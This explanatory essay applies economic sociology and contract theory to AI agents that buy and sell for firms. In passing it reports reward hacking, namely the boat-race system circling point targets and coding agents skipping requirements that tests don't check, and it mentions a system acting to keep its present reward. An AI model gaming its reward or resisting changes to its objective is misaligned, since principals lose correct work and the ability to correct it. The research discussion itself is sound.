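# Social embeddedness and the alignment of AI agents that act in markets

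## What social embeddedness is and why it matters for AI traders

Social embeddedness is the dependence of economic action on social ties, shared norms and institutions outside the transaction itself. Suppose a dress company sends fabric for 500 dresses to a sewing shop it has used for ten years. Their written agreement covers the style, quantity, price per piece and delivery date. It doesn't cover fabric that puckers when sewn, but both firms expect the shop to stop and call before it sews 500 bad dresses. If the fabric won't work for the design, the shop expects the company to look for another use for it, perhaps a short jacket instead of a long one, before refusing to pay. The company also expects the shop to take an occasional rush job at the usual price, and the shop expects some work in slack months even when a rival would charge a little less.

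Like most agreements, their order is an *incomplete contract*, meaning it leaves open what should happen in some circumstances. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means the promise to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, even though it looks complete.

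*Informal norms* fill many of the gaps. These are shared rules of conduct that people uphold without courts, through approval, disapproval or the loss of business. The dress company and the shop also rely on *trust*, a willingness to be vulnerable to the other side's choices because one expects it not to take advantage. *Reciprocity* means answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with retaliation, even when doing so leaves one worse off.

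All of this developed between people. A *trading agent* is an AI system that searches, bargains, prices, buys or sells for someone else. The person or firm it acts for is its *principal*, and the other party to the deal is the *counterparty*. The agent works toward an *explicit objective*, a stated goal or measured reward that someone has told or trained it to pursue, such as the lowest price per dress. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that choose and buy goods for a consumer, and agents that bargain for people, possibly against other agents. We don't yet know what would happen to the unwritten obligations between the dress company and the sewing shop if such systems took over much of the buying and selling.

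### Where honest dealing comes from

This sense of the word "embedded" goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that people in societies before the modern market produced and exchanged goods as part of kinship, religion and politics, and that market society was an attempt to separate the economy from those relations. Many sociologists and historians came to accept that calculation had replaced obligation as the basis of trade. Most economists disagreed, arguing that people had calculated all along.

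Granovetter (1985), in *Economic Action and Social Structure*, argued that social ties mattered less in earlier societies than Polanyi's followers believed, and that they matter more in modern markets than economists allow. Taking up a problem from Thomas Hobbes, he asked why daily business is not full of force and fraud when nothing in the idea of self-interest rules them out.

One explanation of why traders don't cheat assumes that people act alone and only calculate their own interest. In the textbook market, cheating is unprofitable because there are so many buyers and sellers that anyone who meets a cheat can move on to another trader. This breaks down when a market has few participants and they have sunk money into dealing with one another. Economists such as Oliver Williamson therefore turned to institutions, arguing that elaborate contracts, deferred pay or a boss's authority give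 people too much to lose by cheating. Granovetter replied that these arrangements substitute for trust without creating it, and that people who only calculated their own interest would put their ingenuity into evading them. He called this view of people "undersocialized".

The opposite answer is that people have absorbed the norms of their society and obey them more or less automatically. Granovetter granted that some general morality must exist, since without it nobody would hand a gas station attendant a 20-dollar bill for five dollars' worth of gas. But he thought it could be the main explanation only when the parties are strangers, are unlikely to meet again, and don't expect others they might deal with to hear how they behaved. His example is an economist who leaves a tip in a roadside restaurant far from home. Even there, he doubted that morality would survive a large cost. Because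 this "oversocialized" person has already internalized the rules, it doesn't matter to them who is on the other side of the deal, just as it doesn't matter to the calculator.

Granovetter thought social embeddedness matters a great deal. People prefer to trade with those they know, or with those whom someone they trust has dealt with. Information from one's own past dealings is easy to get, and it is richer and more reliable than a general reputation. A partner who hopes for more business also has a reason to deal fairly. And people who trade with each other for a long time tend to form a social relationship, in which each strongly expects the other not to take advantage. Granovetter compared a crowd in a burning theater, where each person has reason to run because nobody can count on the others to walk, with a family in a burning house, whose members don't trample one another.

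He tested the idea against Williamson's claim that complex, recurring dealings tend to move inside a single firm, where a manager can settle disputes by giving orders. Robert Eccles's study of home builders in Massachusetts found that general contractors worked with the same subcontractors for years, rarely using more than two or three in a given trade, although many others were available. Williamson's claim would lead us to expect the contractors to hire these workers as employees instead. Managers' authority inside a firm could also be weaker than it looked. At a chemical plant that Melville Dalton observed, department heads helped one another hide parts from head-office auditors.

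That last case shows why Granovetter did not treat ties as good in themselves. An embezzler needs someone's trust, and bid riggers must be able to rely on each other. The diamond trade, where dealers seal large sales with a handshake, has also had inside thefts. Close ties therefore make both honest dealing and large-scale fraud easier, and which prevails depends on who is tied to whom. Granovetter (2005) later defined embeddedness broadly as the extent to which economic action is linked to action or institutions whose content, goals or processes are non-economic.

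This is persuasive as criticism but rather imprecise as a theory. In *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, Uzzi (1996) objected that a theory in which social relations sometimes help exchange and sometimes derail it is too vague to test against rivals. Two bodies of fieldwork make the theory more specific.

### What businesses do with their contracts

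Granovetter drew much of his evidence about dealings between firms from *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963). Stewart Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. He wanted to know when manufacturers use contract, by which he meant careful planning for future contingencies and the use or threat of legal sanctions.

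Buyers and sellers planned less than a lawyer would expect. Buyers sent purchase orders with their own terms printed on the back, sellers replied with forms that carried different terms, and ten of the 12 purchasing agents interviewed said the terms often conflicted. The companies usually went ahead with the deal anyway. One large maker of packaging audited its orders for five days in each of four years and found that between 59.5 and 75 percent of them had no agreed terms or no valid contract. The two sides still nearly always agreed on what the seller would deliver and at what price.

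When disputes arose, they relied on the law even less. A buyer who cancels an order breaches the contract and legally owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. One purchasing agent told him that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other." None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been in a contract case that went through trial.

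Macaulay found that nearly everyone accepted two norms: keeping commitments and standing behind one's product. Several pressures supported these norms. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for five to 25 years. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and buyers wanted good treatment in the next shortage. Word of bad conduct traveled through trade associations and country clubs. Some businessmen thought detailed planning was harmful because it signaled distrust and got them performance "only to the letter of the contract." Firms did turn to law when the stakes were unusually high or the relationship was already over, for example after a manufacturer cancelled a car dealer's franchise.

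Macaulay acknowledged that his study's sampling bias might be considerable, since seventeen of the companies made machinery and none made food or textiles. In a comment printed with the article, the sociologist William Evan asked how often such dealings occurred and under what conditions, and complained that Macaulay gave too little weight to bargaining power. A salesman who "had to" accept a cancellation may have been honoring a custom or giving in to a customer he couldn't risk losing. Even so, Klein (2013) notes in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay* that economists and management scholars regard the article as the foundation of modern work on *relational contracts*, informal agreements that both sides keep because they value their future dealings.

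### What close ties are worth, and when they do harm

The sociologist Brian Uzzi chose to study the New York garment trade because social ties seem like they should matter little there, since starting a firm costs little and substitutes are plentiful. He spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. Without prompting from theory, they distinguished two kinds of business relationship. In "arm's-length" relationships, only price mattered. In "close" ones, the partners trusted each other, shared detailed information (which designs were selling, how a fabric behaves) and solved problems together.

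Most close ties began with an introduction. In one case, a man named Norman asked a contractor to help Diana, a struggling manufacturer the contractor barely knew. The contractor cut her garments for 40 cents apiece when the work was worth 80, with no contract, collateral or promise of future orders. Her company recovered, and she and the contractor formed a lasting relationship.

A harder test came when a manufacturer decided to move all its production to Asia. The owner told his close contractors in person nine months ahead, but didn't tell the arm's-length ones. In purely self-interested terms this was foolish, because contractors who know a customer is leaving have good reason to let quality slip. One of the close contractors, whom Uzzi interviewed separately, said he had kept his quality up to repay the owner for telling him. This is a single episode, but it is the right kind of evidence,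 because the prospect of future orders can't explain good conduct once both sides know there will be none.

Uzzi then looked for the same pattern in garment union records, which listed the share of each contractor's work that went to each manufacturer. About a quarter of the 479 contractors he studied closed during 1991. He measured the closeness of a contractor's ties by how concentrated its work was, using the sum of its squared shares. A shop that sends 40, 50 and 10 percent of its output to three customers scores 0.40² + 0.50² + 0.10² = 0.42, and a shop with a single customer scores 1. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance of failure fell from 27 percent for the shops with the most scattered business to 14 percent for those with the most concentrated.

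The harm from too much closeness appeared in how a contractor's customers dealt with their other contractors. Contractors did best when those customers kept a mix of close and arm's-length ties, and were more likely to fail when the customers dealt with everyone at arm's length or worked only within a tight circle. *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (Uzzi, 1997) describes the same threshold, past which close ties leave firms exposed to outside shocks or cut them off from information beyond their network. Feelings can also do damage; one executive said that a close partner who felt cheated would stay in business "just long enough to get even."

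These figures don't establish which way the cause runs, as Uzzi acknowledges in the 1996 paper. Shops that look likely to survive may attract steady customers, and concentrated business could reflect large, stable orders more than friendship. Uzzi's controls for each firm's age, size and number of customers help, but the data cover only one year of failures in one city's dress trade. Ties also seem to have financial value outside the dress trade. In *Embeddedness in the Making of Financial Capital*, Uzzi used national data on small-business lending and found that firms with social attachments to their lender paid lower interest rates.

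### The erosion claim

The *erosion claim* is the worry that AI agents trading in such markets with explicit objectives weaken the norms, trust and reciprocity that trade depends on. The claim is best understood as a series of linked steps.

1. Agents miss unwritten terms. An objective, like a contract, never covers everything, and an agent that pursues only what it covers will pass over the rest.
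2. Agents alter the conditions for repeat dealing. If software can find and check a new supplier in seconds, each side has less to lose by dropping the other.
3. The incentives and controls that come with agents change how people respond. A sewing shop that gets a score on every delivery may stop doing the favors that the score leaves out.
4. People behave differently through machines. An owner who would never squeeze an old supplier over the telephone may let an agent do it, and the supplier may feel it owes an agent nothing.
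5. The change spreads, as firms that kept a norm because others kept it see less reason to go on.

The links can fail separately. An agent might know the customs of the garment trade perfectly and still change shops every week because changing has become easy. Or it might miss every unwritten term while the two owners keep phoning each other to fix the problems, in which case their relationship erodes little. Harm to one relationship also doesn't spread to others unless something carries it.

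Macaulay's interviews give the claim some initial plausibility. The people who practiced give-and-take were mostly in sales and purchasing, the jobs a trading agent would take over. Financial controllers, who wanted risks defined and operations under control, tended to prefer formal contracts. An agent with a measured target may well behave more like a controller. Competition between principals could have a similar effect. Hadfield and Koh point out that people can choose an agent's preferences far more freely than those of a human negotiator, and warn of a race to the bottom in which principals pick ever tougher bargainers and destroy part of the gains from trade. They also stress that, although developers build agents to optimize, nobody can be sure what a given agent is optimizing. Its stated objective is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will keep a norm.

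### The view that commerce builds trust

Some earlier thinkers believed nearly the reverse, that commerce builds trust between strangers. Albert Hirschman traced this view through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when, as Granovetter recounts, writers came to see the pursuit of gain as civilized and gentle, and as a check on more dangerous passions. On this view, people who live by trade learn to keep their word to anyone who might become a customer, and whoever gets cheated can go elsewhere. Trading agents that make it easier to find partners would then extend honest dealing to firms that have no Norman to introduce them.

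The harms of close ties also support the view. Adam Smith complained that when people of the same trade meet, the talk ends in a conspiracy to raise prices. Foreign companies trying to sell in Japan in the early 1980s faced industrial groups that bought from each other out of decades-old loyalty. An agent with no loyalties would at least consider the outsider's bid. If Uzzi is right about the threshold, some firms would benefit from weaker ties to their usual partners.

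His garment makers' accounts only partly support the rival view. Several said that friendship had come with the business, so trade does create ties, but those ties seldom began between strangers. One executive guessed that about one in ten contractors hired "off the street" would turn out well, and few firms would risk trying one unless they were very busy. Reputation was a weak guide, because a manufacturer could cheat for years before others heard about it. Norman could connect two firms because each already trusted him and so was willing to trust the other. Agents that brought more strangers together would still need some replacement for that trust.

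## How unwritten terms fill the gaps in an instruction

Suppose the dress company hands its buying to a trading agent and tells it to get the lowest price per dress at acceptable quality. Like the written order, that instruction leaves out the phone call about puckering fabric, the rush jobs and the work in slack months. The order's gaps did little harm while people did the buying, because both firms knew the unwritten terms. The first link in the erosion claim depends on whether an agent would also know those terms and act on them.

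### Why an objective always leaves something out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing an objective for an AI system poses the same problem as drafting a contract. Developers train many systems with a *reward function*, a formula that assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding the points it scored. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

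The economic counterpart of a perfect reward function is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies what a hired person receives for every action in every circumstance. Such a contract would give that person exactly the right incentives, but people can rarely if ever write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons for this and match them to reasons that reward functions go wrong.

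| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of everything that might happen | Designers can't either, so the system causes side effects |
| Thinking a term through and drafting it costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| Courts couldn't observe or verify what matters | No known technique lets the system learn what matters |
| The parties plan to renegotiate once they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward later |
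| The parties leave the gap for a court to fill | Designers leave the gap for a third party to fill |
| One side keeps quiet to protect what it knows | Designers withhold information on purpose, or a system acts to keep its present reward |

A purchasing manager may know that a supplier's goodwill matters but have no number for it, so it stays out of the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

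The comparison between an AI system and an employee has a weak spot, which its proponents acknowledge. An employee has interests of her own, and her employer has to pay her to put his first. An AI system gets its goal from its designer, so their goals would seem to match. But the system pursues the reward as written. Wherever that reward differs from what the designer meant, the two work against each other much as an employer and an employee might, even without any cunning on the system's part.

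### The robot and the vase

The main example comes from earlier research on AI accidents. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one it delivers. When it starts real work, a vase is in its path. The reward depends only on delivering boxes, so the robot takes no account of the vase.

Suppose a person takes the job on the same terms, so much per box and nothing about vases. She walks around the vase. Her agreement contains an *implied term*, an obligation that law, custom or past dealing adds to what an agreement says. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, find it harder to get another, or feel ashamed. The man who hired her knows this, which is partly why he accepted such an incomplete agreement. Implied terms also protect her. If he locks her out of the building, nobody will expect her to finish the boxes.

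Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need norms and institutions from outside the reward for the job. They argue for this by analogy and offer no experiment.

Norms vary so much between communities and situations that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing them all into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The rule "don't break vases," for example, is wrong when avoiding a vase would delay medical equipment that injured people urgently need. It is right again if the vase is sacred and those people believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want an AI system to predict whether the people around it would condemn an action, and to count predicted condemnation against the action. *Normative competence* is the ability to detect what a community condemns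 and adjust conduct to it.

The agent has to predict how a group would react, so learning what one person wants would not be enough. The owner of the dress company might be delighted with a price cut that everyone else in the garment trade would call a disgrace.

To follow an unwritten norm, an agent has to predict disapproval and also be deterred by it. The woman carrying boxes knows that people would blame her, and she minds. A system that predicted disapproval but wasn't deterred would understand the norm and break it anyway. A robot can't feel ashamed, and firing it would mean little. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that outside penalties are hard to carry over to machines, but they think a designer could imitate conscience by subtracting from the reward whenever the system predicts disapproval.

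### What a measured saving can cost

Even a designer who knows exactly what a reward omits can do harm by increasing the reward for what it includes. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens in human employment. They start with the dispute over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Critics say this will lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

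Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest formal case is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between work that nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over detail (t₁), and work that the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time (t₂). The contractor's pay is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if t₁ is zero, that attention to either kind of work is equally tiring, and that the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for the fixed sum alone.

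Without a bonus, the contractor doesn't care how the effort is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. If there is any bonus, however small, the contractor puts all the effort into the measured work, which is no more tiring and pays better, and the job ends up worthless. So the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

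The same trouble can arise in purchasing. Let p stand for how hard an agent presses a supplier on price, and count everything in thousands of dollars. Pressure saves p on the order, but it costs p²/20 in the supplier's goodwill, which the buyer will miss when it needs a rush job or help in a shortage. The true value to the buyer is

V(p) = p − p²/20.

| Pressure (p) | Measured saving | Goodwill lost | True value |
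|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each additional unit of pressure, p, saves another $1,000 but also uses up goodwill worth p/10 thousand dollars. True value therefore peaks at $5,000 when p = 10 and falls as pressure increases further. At p = 20, the measured saving is twice what it was at p = 10, but the true value is zero.

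An agent rewarded only for savings has no reason to stop at 10. Halving the reward for each dollar saved wouldn't help, because the greatest pressure would still bring the highest reward. The firm could cap the pressure or add an estimate of goodwill to the reward, but either would require some idea of the shape of the curve. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest rewarding a system for the wider results of the activity it contributes to. Economists call the human version "selling the firm to the agent". A purchasing agent's reward might be the profit on a whole season's dresses, although that figure arrives late and depends on much besides purchasing.

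In the 1991 model, the harm comes from a person's limited attention, but software may be able to haggle and be courteous at the same time. The purchasing example is different because the pressure on the supplier is itself harmful. An agent that saved the same money by finding an unused discount on thread would not lose the buyer any goodwill. Rewarding savings is therefore dangerous when the easiest way to save is at the supplier's expense.

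Programming may offer a present-day parallel. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of the tests that developers use to grade coding agents, suggests that agents may recognize an unstated requirement but skip it because, when rewards are based on tests, they earn no reward for behavior that the tests don't check. The paper also gives another possible explanation, which is that developers often instruct such agents to change as little as possible.

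### How the law supplies missing terms

Courts have long filled gaps in agreements. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) traces one line of English cases to *The Moorcock* of 1889. A wharf owner had rented out a ship's berth without promising in the agreement that it was safe. The court inferred a duty to take reasonable care over the berth's safety, because the deal would have been unworkable otherwise. In a later English case, the court imagined a bystander suggesting the missing term during negotiations. The term belongs in the contract if both parties would have snapped "Oh, of course!"

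The Uniform Commercial Code, the main American statute on sales of goods, gives courts more specific instructions. It treats an agreement as the parties' whole bargain, including what a court can infer from circumstances. One source is *usage of trade*, which the Code defines as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that a party may justifiably expect it in the deal at hand (quoted in Lisa Bernstein's *Custom in the Courts*, 2015). Another is *course of dealing*, the parties' own conduct in earlier transactions. If sewing shops generally stop and call about bad fabric, a court could treat the call as a usage of trade. If only this shop does it, and has done so for ten years, the call might count as a course of dealing.

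The law also imposes a duty of good faith. For example, a seller whose contract lets it set the price later must keep to reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in its trade. Under a section of the Code reprinted in Open Casebook's *Performance*, usage and past dealings may explain or supplement even a document that the parties meant as their final word. Written terms are supposed to prevail in a conflict, but Bernstein found that courts tend to call a usage consistent with the writing unless it "totally negates" the written term. A trading agent that looked only at the document could therefore get its principal's legal obligations wrong.

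The customs of a trade would be hard to learn from court decisions. Bernstein studied the reported sales cases about trade usage from 1970 to 2007. Expert witnesses testified in at most 31.5 percent of them. In most cases, the only evidence for the custom was the word of the parties or their employees, who had a stake in the outcome. No one in any case produced data showing that traders regularly followed the alleged practice.

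### Norms for a live relationship and norms for a dead one

Bernstein has a deeper objection to courts that enforce custom, and it matters a good deal for AI agents. *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996) examines the private legal system of the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated disputes since 1896. Members must bring their disputes with one another to its arbitrators, who are industry experts. These arbitrators relied on custom less than an ordinary judge does, although one would expect experts to rely on it more. They applied the written contract and the association's trade rules strictly, and did not let trade usage or past dealings change either.

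Her explanation is that traders follow different norms at different times. *Relationship-preserving norms* guide them while they are performing a contract and settling problems between themselves. *End-game norms* are those they want an outsider to apply once the relationship has broken down. Suppose a feed mill accepts grain a day late several times without complaint. It does this to be a good customer and hasn't agreed to change the delivery date. If the two firms end up in arbitration, the mill may want the arbitrator to apply the date in the contract.

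The mill takes a risk by being patient if a court may later treat its patience as evidence of what the contract meant. Bernstein argues that the Code's approach makes traders less willing to adjust for one another, and makes it hard for them to keep an understanding outside the law even when both want to. Some industries have left the public legal system. *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) reports that the cotton trade has almost entirely replaced it with private rules and merchant tribunals.

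An agent that enforces every clause applies end-game norms to an ongoing relationship. For example, it charges the late fee on the first late delivery because the contract allows it. The supplier has only seen customers do that when they were leaving, so it could reasonably conclude that this customer is leaving too. The agent would have read the contract correctly but misunderstood what the clause was for. The businessmen Macaulay studied avoided quoting clauses at each other if they wanted more business.

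An agent can also err in the other direction by treating past favors as rights, such as by demanding rush jobs at the usual price because the shop has always agreed. Good records may make this worse. A purchasing manager who waives a late fee by phone leaves little trace, but an agent may log every waiver, and the other side's lawyer could present the log as a course of dealing. A cautious principal might then tell its agent to waive nothing, so software could make Bernstein's worry about courts more serious.

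Her evidence from grain traders doesn't prove that traders in general want strict arbitration. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, a reply to her article, agreed that trade offers good conditions for norms, since traders meet often and can stop dealing with anyone who misbehaves. But he doubted that the resulting rules are efficient. Organized groups with shared interests wrote the grain rules, and a grain trader has no practical way to choose a partner outside those groups. An agent that learned the norms of such a market would partly learn what suited the people who wrote them down.

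### What language models already know

In 2018 it was natural to picture an AI system as a robot that had no information except its reward. Today's trading agents mostly run on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so nobody has to tell them that people dislike broken vases. If unwritten norms appear throughout that writing, the first step in the erosion claim may no longer hold.

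There is strong evidence that AI models can predict what Americans consider appropriate in everyday situations. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 settings to get 555 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had 555 Americans each rate the appropriateness of 50 situations from 0 to 9, and asked models to predict the average ratings. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people did. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of them, GPT-5 beat 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96 percent.

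The comparison between models and people was a little uneven, because the models had to predict the average rating while each person just gave their own. Strimling and colleagues respond that a person's rating is also an estimate of the shared norm. More troubling for an agent's principal, the models tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people's average was 6.4. If agents from several developers make the same mistakes, a firm can't avoid them by changing suppliers.

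Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to predict what people will do about a wrong act, which is also different from knowing that the act is wrong. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares models with people on how observers respond when someone breaks a norm. Most of the closed commercial models matched human ratings of the act itself fairly well. But models expected too much action where people preferred restraint, and open-source models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent. An agent with that bias might publicize a supplier's small lapse in a trade where people would let it pass.

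Arbel and Hoffman ran the test closest to commercial practice. They took three real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers chose among four outcomes. Lay people picked the right one 55 percent of the time and lawyers 59 percent. Six AI models averaged 88 percent. On 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, the models scored 87 percent.

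The models did much better when the hidden clause matched the usual market or legal term. Their accuracy was 93.6 percent in those cases and 59.8 percent when the clause went against the usual term, according to a rough classification that Arbel and Hoffman made with a model's help. Guessing would give only 25 percent, so the models were using the rest of the document as well as convention. But all six models missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a conventional term.

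One of the three original contracts shows how convention misleads readers. A tea company told its bottle maker that it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden clause required the tea company to pay for bottles made based on a forecast, but many lawyers assumed that only signed purchase orders would count. The models did better than the lawyers on this question, though no better than lay readers. Arbel and Hoffman then asked what price the bottle maker could charge. In the 84 runs where a model had answered the first question correctly, it never answered the second correctly. In nearly all of them, it chose the price listed elsewhere in the contract, but the clause allowed either the current price or the cost of materials plus storage.

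These scores are weaker evidence about the erosion claim than they seem, because every hidden clause was one that somebody had written down. Bernstein argues that written clauses often state what the parties want when things have gone wrong. A model that recovered the bottle clause perfectly would bill the tea company, but Macaulay's interviews suggest that two firms hoping to keep trading might well have split the loss over the phone. Arbel and Hoffman limit their claim to terms on which the parties agreed or would have agreed, and exclude gaps that the parties didn't want a court to fill.

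Agents also do worse when they must act on an unstated requirement than when someone asks them about one. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, each with something important left unsaid. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward a project's emails to a new vendor, which any sensible employee would do only after removing the internal comments on pricing. The agent could discover each unstated requirement by exploring the simulated environment. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so this figure doesn't show how often agents fail at ordinary work. Newer models will probably score higher, but the results show that a model can have plenty of general knowledge and still not apply it unprompted.

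Shopping agents show the same weakness. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), seven models searched for products that met a customer's needs, some stated outright and some only hinted at. Average accuracy fell from 51.8 percent with at most one hinted requirement to 27.2 percent with three or more. Adding stated requirements had no such effect, so the drop came from the hints rather than the number of requirements.

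None of these studies tests the customs of a particular trade, let alone those of two firms. The understanding between the dress company and the sewing shop may exist only in the memories of the people who worked it out, in which case a model can't have learned it from text. An agent could ask them, but agents are not yet good at knowing when to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested agents that operate mobile phones on instructions with missing details, some of which were recoverable from the user's history and some of which only the user could supply. By default, even the best agents asked for only 44.3 percent of the details that only the user could supply, and between 23 and 40 percent of the questions they asked were unnecessary. A purchasing agent with the same habits would often fail to ask the owner about the rush jobs before it moved the work to a cheaper shop.

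## How repeat dealing keeps informal promises, and what AI agents change

An agent that did ask about the rush jobs might still move the work elsewhere. Whether it stays depends largely on how much the continuing relationship is worth. Economists explain much of the good conduct between firms by arguing that each firm keeps its informal promises because it would lose valuable business if it broke them. This explanation can be written as a single inequality, and AI agents could change every term in it.

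Firms make informal promises even when they have detailed contracts. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. A court can enforce only what the parties could specify in advance and can prove afterward. Firms that work together can also make promises about things that only they can judge, such as whether the finishing on a dress is good. But because no outsider will enforce these promises, each side must find them worth keeping when the time comes.

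### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose careful finishing is worth $10,000 a month to the dress company and costs the sewing shop $4,000. Working together gives them a joint surplus of $6,000 a month. Each firm has a *fallback*, which is what it could get if the relationship ended (economists call it the outside option). The company could hire an ordinary shop by the job, and the shop could sew for ordinary customers. Suppose the two fallbacks add up to $3,000 a month.

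The company pays part of the price in advance and promises to pay the rest, b, once it has seen good work. If the shop skimps, it saves 4 but loses b, so it gains 4 − b. If the shop does good work and the company refuses to pay the rest, the company gains b. Raising b makes the shop less tempted to cheat and the company more tempted, but the two gains always add up to 4.

To see what a cheat loses, assume that the other firm never relies on its word again, so that both get only their fallbacks from the next month on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm puts on a dollar next month compared with a dollar today. A dollar in two months has weight δ², and so on, and the sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1 − δ). Each firm keeps its promise if its temptation is no greater than δ/(1 − δ) times its own monthly gain over its fallback. Adding the two firms' conditions together gives

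total temptation ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (surplus from the relationship − surplus from the fallback).

When this holds, the firms can set the advance payment so that neither wants to cheat. Baker and colleagues derive the same rule with 1/r in place of δ/(1 − δ), where r is the interest rate per period. The formula assumes the same deal every month. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that the best self-enforcing agreement can often take this stationary form, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks.

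In the example, 4 must be no greater than 3 × δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Impatience lowers δ, and so does doubt about whether the firms will be able to trade next month. If both firms were perfectly patient, a δ of 4/7 would mean that each month they had about a 57 percent chance of being able to trade the next month.

Now suppose δ is 0.7 and the market outside the relationship gets better.

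| Joint fallback | Monthly gain from staying together | Smallest δ that works | Joint surplus when δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.40 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.57 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 5 |

In the last row, the future gains from staying together are worth only about 2.3, less than the temptation of 4, so the relationship fails and joint surplus falls from 6 to 5. Working together would still have been better for both firms, but neither can believe the other's promise. At this δ, the relationship breaks once the joint fallback passes about 4.3. Between that point and 6, the firms are worse off than they were before the market improved.

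Baker and colleagues prove a similar result about employment. Access to a mediocre *spot market*, where people trade once at the going price and promise nothing further, can rule out a better arrangement inside a firm. The market only has to be good enough that an employer who broke a promise would have a tolerable alternative.

The temptation to break an informal agreement can also change from month to month. A supplier is tempted to abandon the agreed price when the outside price of its goods jumps, and the buyer is tempted when the outside price collapses. The agreement has to hold even when the temptation is greatest. Baker and colleagues conclude that firms facing wide price swings have a reason to buy their suppliers, because an owner already has the goods and no one is tempted by the outside price anymore. They also discuss the economist Benjamin Klein, who argued that after such a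 shock a firm may break an informal agreement by enforcing the written one. The agent that charges the first late fee would break an informal agreement in the same way, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The inequality describes two calculating firms, a view of people that Granovetter called undersocialized. It can't explain the contractor in Uzzi's study who kept up his quality for a customer he knew was leaving for Asia. With no future orders, the right-hand side is zero, so the inequality predicts that he would skimp. People therefore sometimes keep promises even when the inequality doesn't hold. Software that pursues a measured objective resembles the calculating firm more than that contractor did, so the inequality may predict the behavior of trading agents more accurately than that of the people they replace.

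### How markets and personal exchange undermine each other

The value of the fallback, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends on what everyone else is doing, because a market is only useful if other people are in it. *Reciprocal Exchange* (Kranton, 1996) models this dependence. It studies exchange in which people give goods, services or information now and expect a return in kind later, and one of its examples is the contractors of the New York garment industry.

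In the model, each person can make one kind of good and wants different goods at different times. A person in the market carries money and searches for someone who makes what she wants. A person with a regular partner skips the search, and the two produce for each other when asked, but she can have only what her partner makes.

People can trade in the market or with regular partners, and the more they do one, the less attractive the other becomes. When more people use the market, a buyer finds a seller sooner. But someone who cheats a regular partner can also find a replacement more easily, so personal promises become harder to enforce. When more people trade with regular partners, fewer use the market and searching there takes longer. Cheats then suffer more, and personal exchange works better.

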